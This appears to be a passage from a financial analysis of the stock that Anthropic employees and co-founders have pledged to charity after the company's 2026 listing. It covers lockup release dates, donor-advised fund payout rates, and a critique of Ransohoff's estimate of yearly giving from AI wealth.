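Anthropic recorded about $2.6 billion in charges for matching employee share donations in 2025 and the first and third quarters of 2026 combined. If it records each charge when an employee completes a gift, dividing the charges by plausible share prices at the time implies that it gave roughly 50 million to 90 million matching shares. Employees would have given another 20 million to 40 million of their own.

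| | Shares | Value at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred, including the match (estimate) | 70 million to 130 million | $8 billion to $16 billion |
| Pledged by September but not transferred, including the match | About 800 million | $97 billion |

The second row assumes that Anthropic's reserve excludes matching shares it had already handed over. The first row leaves out the second quarter, whose match charge is uncertain, and any gifts before 2025. Those early gifts could involve many shares, because each share was worth so little then. But if Anthropic records some charges before employees transfer their stock, fewer shares have been transferred.

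Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which share price is used. The same completed gifts were worth only about $3.5 billion on the days employees made them. A sponsor that managed to sell its stock while Anthropic was private has roughly what it was worth when donated, plus any investment returns, to grant, while one that kept the stock may have several times more.

Some of this stock may be outside donor-advised funds, since employees can also give shares directly to operating charities. The proxies that Rijo found among the S-1 exhibits confirm that at least two charitable organizations owned shares before the listing, but they do not show how much stock the recipients hold in total.

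### When the shares can move

The lockups last at most 180 days for most holders and 365 days for the co-founders, but a good deal of stock can be released sooner. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes the release schedule from the final prospectus.

| Date | Shares that leave the lockup |
|---|---|
| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, officers and directors, but not the co-founders |
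| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| 17 May 2027 at the latest | Remaining shares under the 180-day lockup |
| Around 17 May 2027 | Part of the co-founders' shares |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest | The rest of the co-founders' shares |

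Anthropic's first-quarter results could end the 180-day lockup early, and its third-quarter results could do the same for the co-founders.

Employees have pledged less of their own stock than the 315 million shares that were free on the first day. Some staff could therefore in principle have begun giving at once, though many must wait until spring to move most of their stock. But the people with free shares are not necessarily those who made large pledges, and many probably wanted cash first to pay taxes or buy a house.

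The shares released from December to February include Class N stock, which belongs mainly to business partners, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the released shares employees own. An employee whose shares are released on 15 December has about two weeks to complete a gift that counts for the 2026 tax year. If many do so, Anthropic will probably report a large charge for matching donations in the fourth quarter.

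#### What the releases could do to the price

About 1.6 billion shares leave the lockup by 2 February, more than Anthropic and its stockholders sold in the public offering. The investor Michael Kramer warns in his MarketWatch article that so much new supply could push the share price down.

If he is right, the promised stock could lose value before most donors can give it away. A drop from $121 to $83 would reduce the value of the three promises by $114 billion. The price has risen by more than a third since he wrote, but the first scheduled release has not happened yet, so his warning has not been tested. Investors have also known the schedule since November, and the price may already reflect it.

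#### After the transfer

Once an employee has transferred shares to a donor-advised fund, the money can reach a working charity within a few weeks if she has already chosen one. If she hasn't, she can take as long as she likes to choose.

Donor-advised funds in the United States hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of that each year, according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026). If an account paid out a quarter of its balance every year and earned no returns, 24% of the original gift would remain after five years.

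The average can also hide accounts that grant nothing. If two donors each have $100 million in their accounts, and one grants half of it in a year while the other grants none, their combined payout rate is 25%.

National totals of charitable giving usually count a gift when it enters a foundation or a donor-advised fund. If employees transfer most of their pledged stock in 2027, reported American giving could jump that year even if food banks and malaria charities have received little of the money.

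### How much donors might spend each year

Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year is the most widely cited guess at how much new giving AI wealth will produce. She published it in May 2026, before the S-1 and the Public Benefit Fund, and built it from three sources:

| Source of money | Her calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of 13% of $900 billion | About $90 billion |
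| Anthropic's employees | A source's estimate, partly adjusted for the higher valuation | About $60 billion |
| Total | | About $370 billion |

Spending 10% of the total each year, as she assumed, would add about $37 billion, or 6%, to American giving, which she put at $600 billion. Only about $15 billion of that would come from Anthropic's employees and co-founders, and the rest would come from the OpenAI Foundation.

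Her estimate of the stock was too high. The seven co-founders owned about 10% of the company before the listing rather than 13%, and employees' pledges and the match came to less than 5% rather than almost 7%. With the later figures and her $900 billion valuation, Anthropic's part would have been about $115 billion instead of $150 billion.

The share price has since risen enough to outweigh that error. At the 3 December close, the co-founders' pledge, employees' pledges and the match were worth $260 billion. With the fund included, Anthropic's promises were worth almost as much as Ransohoff's total for both companies.

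Ransohoff also gave a higher estimate of about $100 billion a year, which assumes both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year. She described all these figures as intended spending and warned that donors may not find enough projects they want to fund.

#### Is 10% a year realistic?

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion of her essay, one participant thinks she may have greatly overestimated the spending, though he says she could also have greatly underestimated it. He notes that even rich people gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier waves of wealth, despite very public efforts to get them to give more.

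Ransohoff applies 10% to money that people have already set aside for philanthropy, while the lower, historical rate describes what rich people give out of everything they own. For stock in a donor-advised fund, the payout rates of those funds are the better guide, because the donor can no longer take the stock back. The historical rate is more relevant to the co-founders, who still own nearly all of the stock they have pledged. If they gave away 1.5% of their original holdings each year, they would take about 53 years to reach 80%.

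The table applies several rates to the values at the 3 December close.

| Yearly rate | Employees and the match | Co-founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund | Total | Compared with US giving in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (upper end of the historical rate) | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.4 billion | 0.9% |
| 5% (roughly the legal minimum for private foundations) | $4.9 billion | $8.2 billion | $5.1 billion | $18 billion | 2.9% |
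| 10% (Ransohoff's assumption) | $9.7 billion | $16 billion | $10 billion | $36 billion | 5.9% |
| 25% (average for donor-advised funds) | $24 billion | $41 billion | $26 billion | $91 billion | 15% |

The three sources are unlikely to pay out at the same rate. Employees who use donor-advised funds may well spend more than 10% a year, while the fund has no payout plan and the co-founders may take decades. If employees' accounts paid out 25% a year, the co-founders gave at the historical rate and the fund gave nothing, the total would be about $27 billion in the first year. More than 90% of that would come from employees' accounts, even though the co-founders have pledged far more stock.

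None of these amounts could reach charities in 2026, and 2027 will probably be a partial year for employees. The market's ability to absorb the share sales is less likely to be the obstacle. Spending 10% a year would mean selling about 300 million shares, and investors traded 857 million on the first day of trading.
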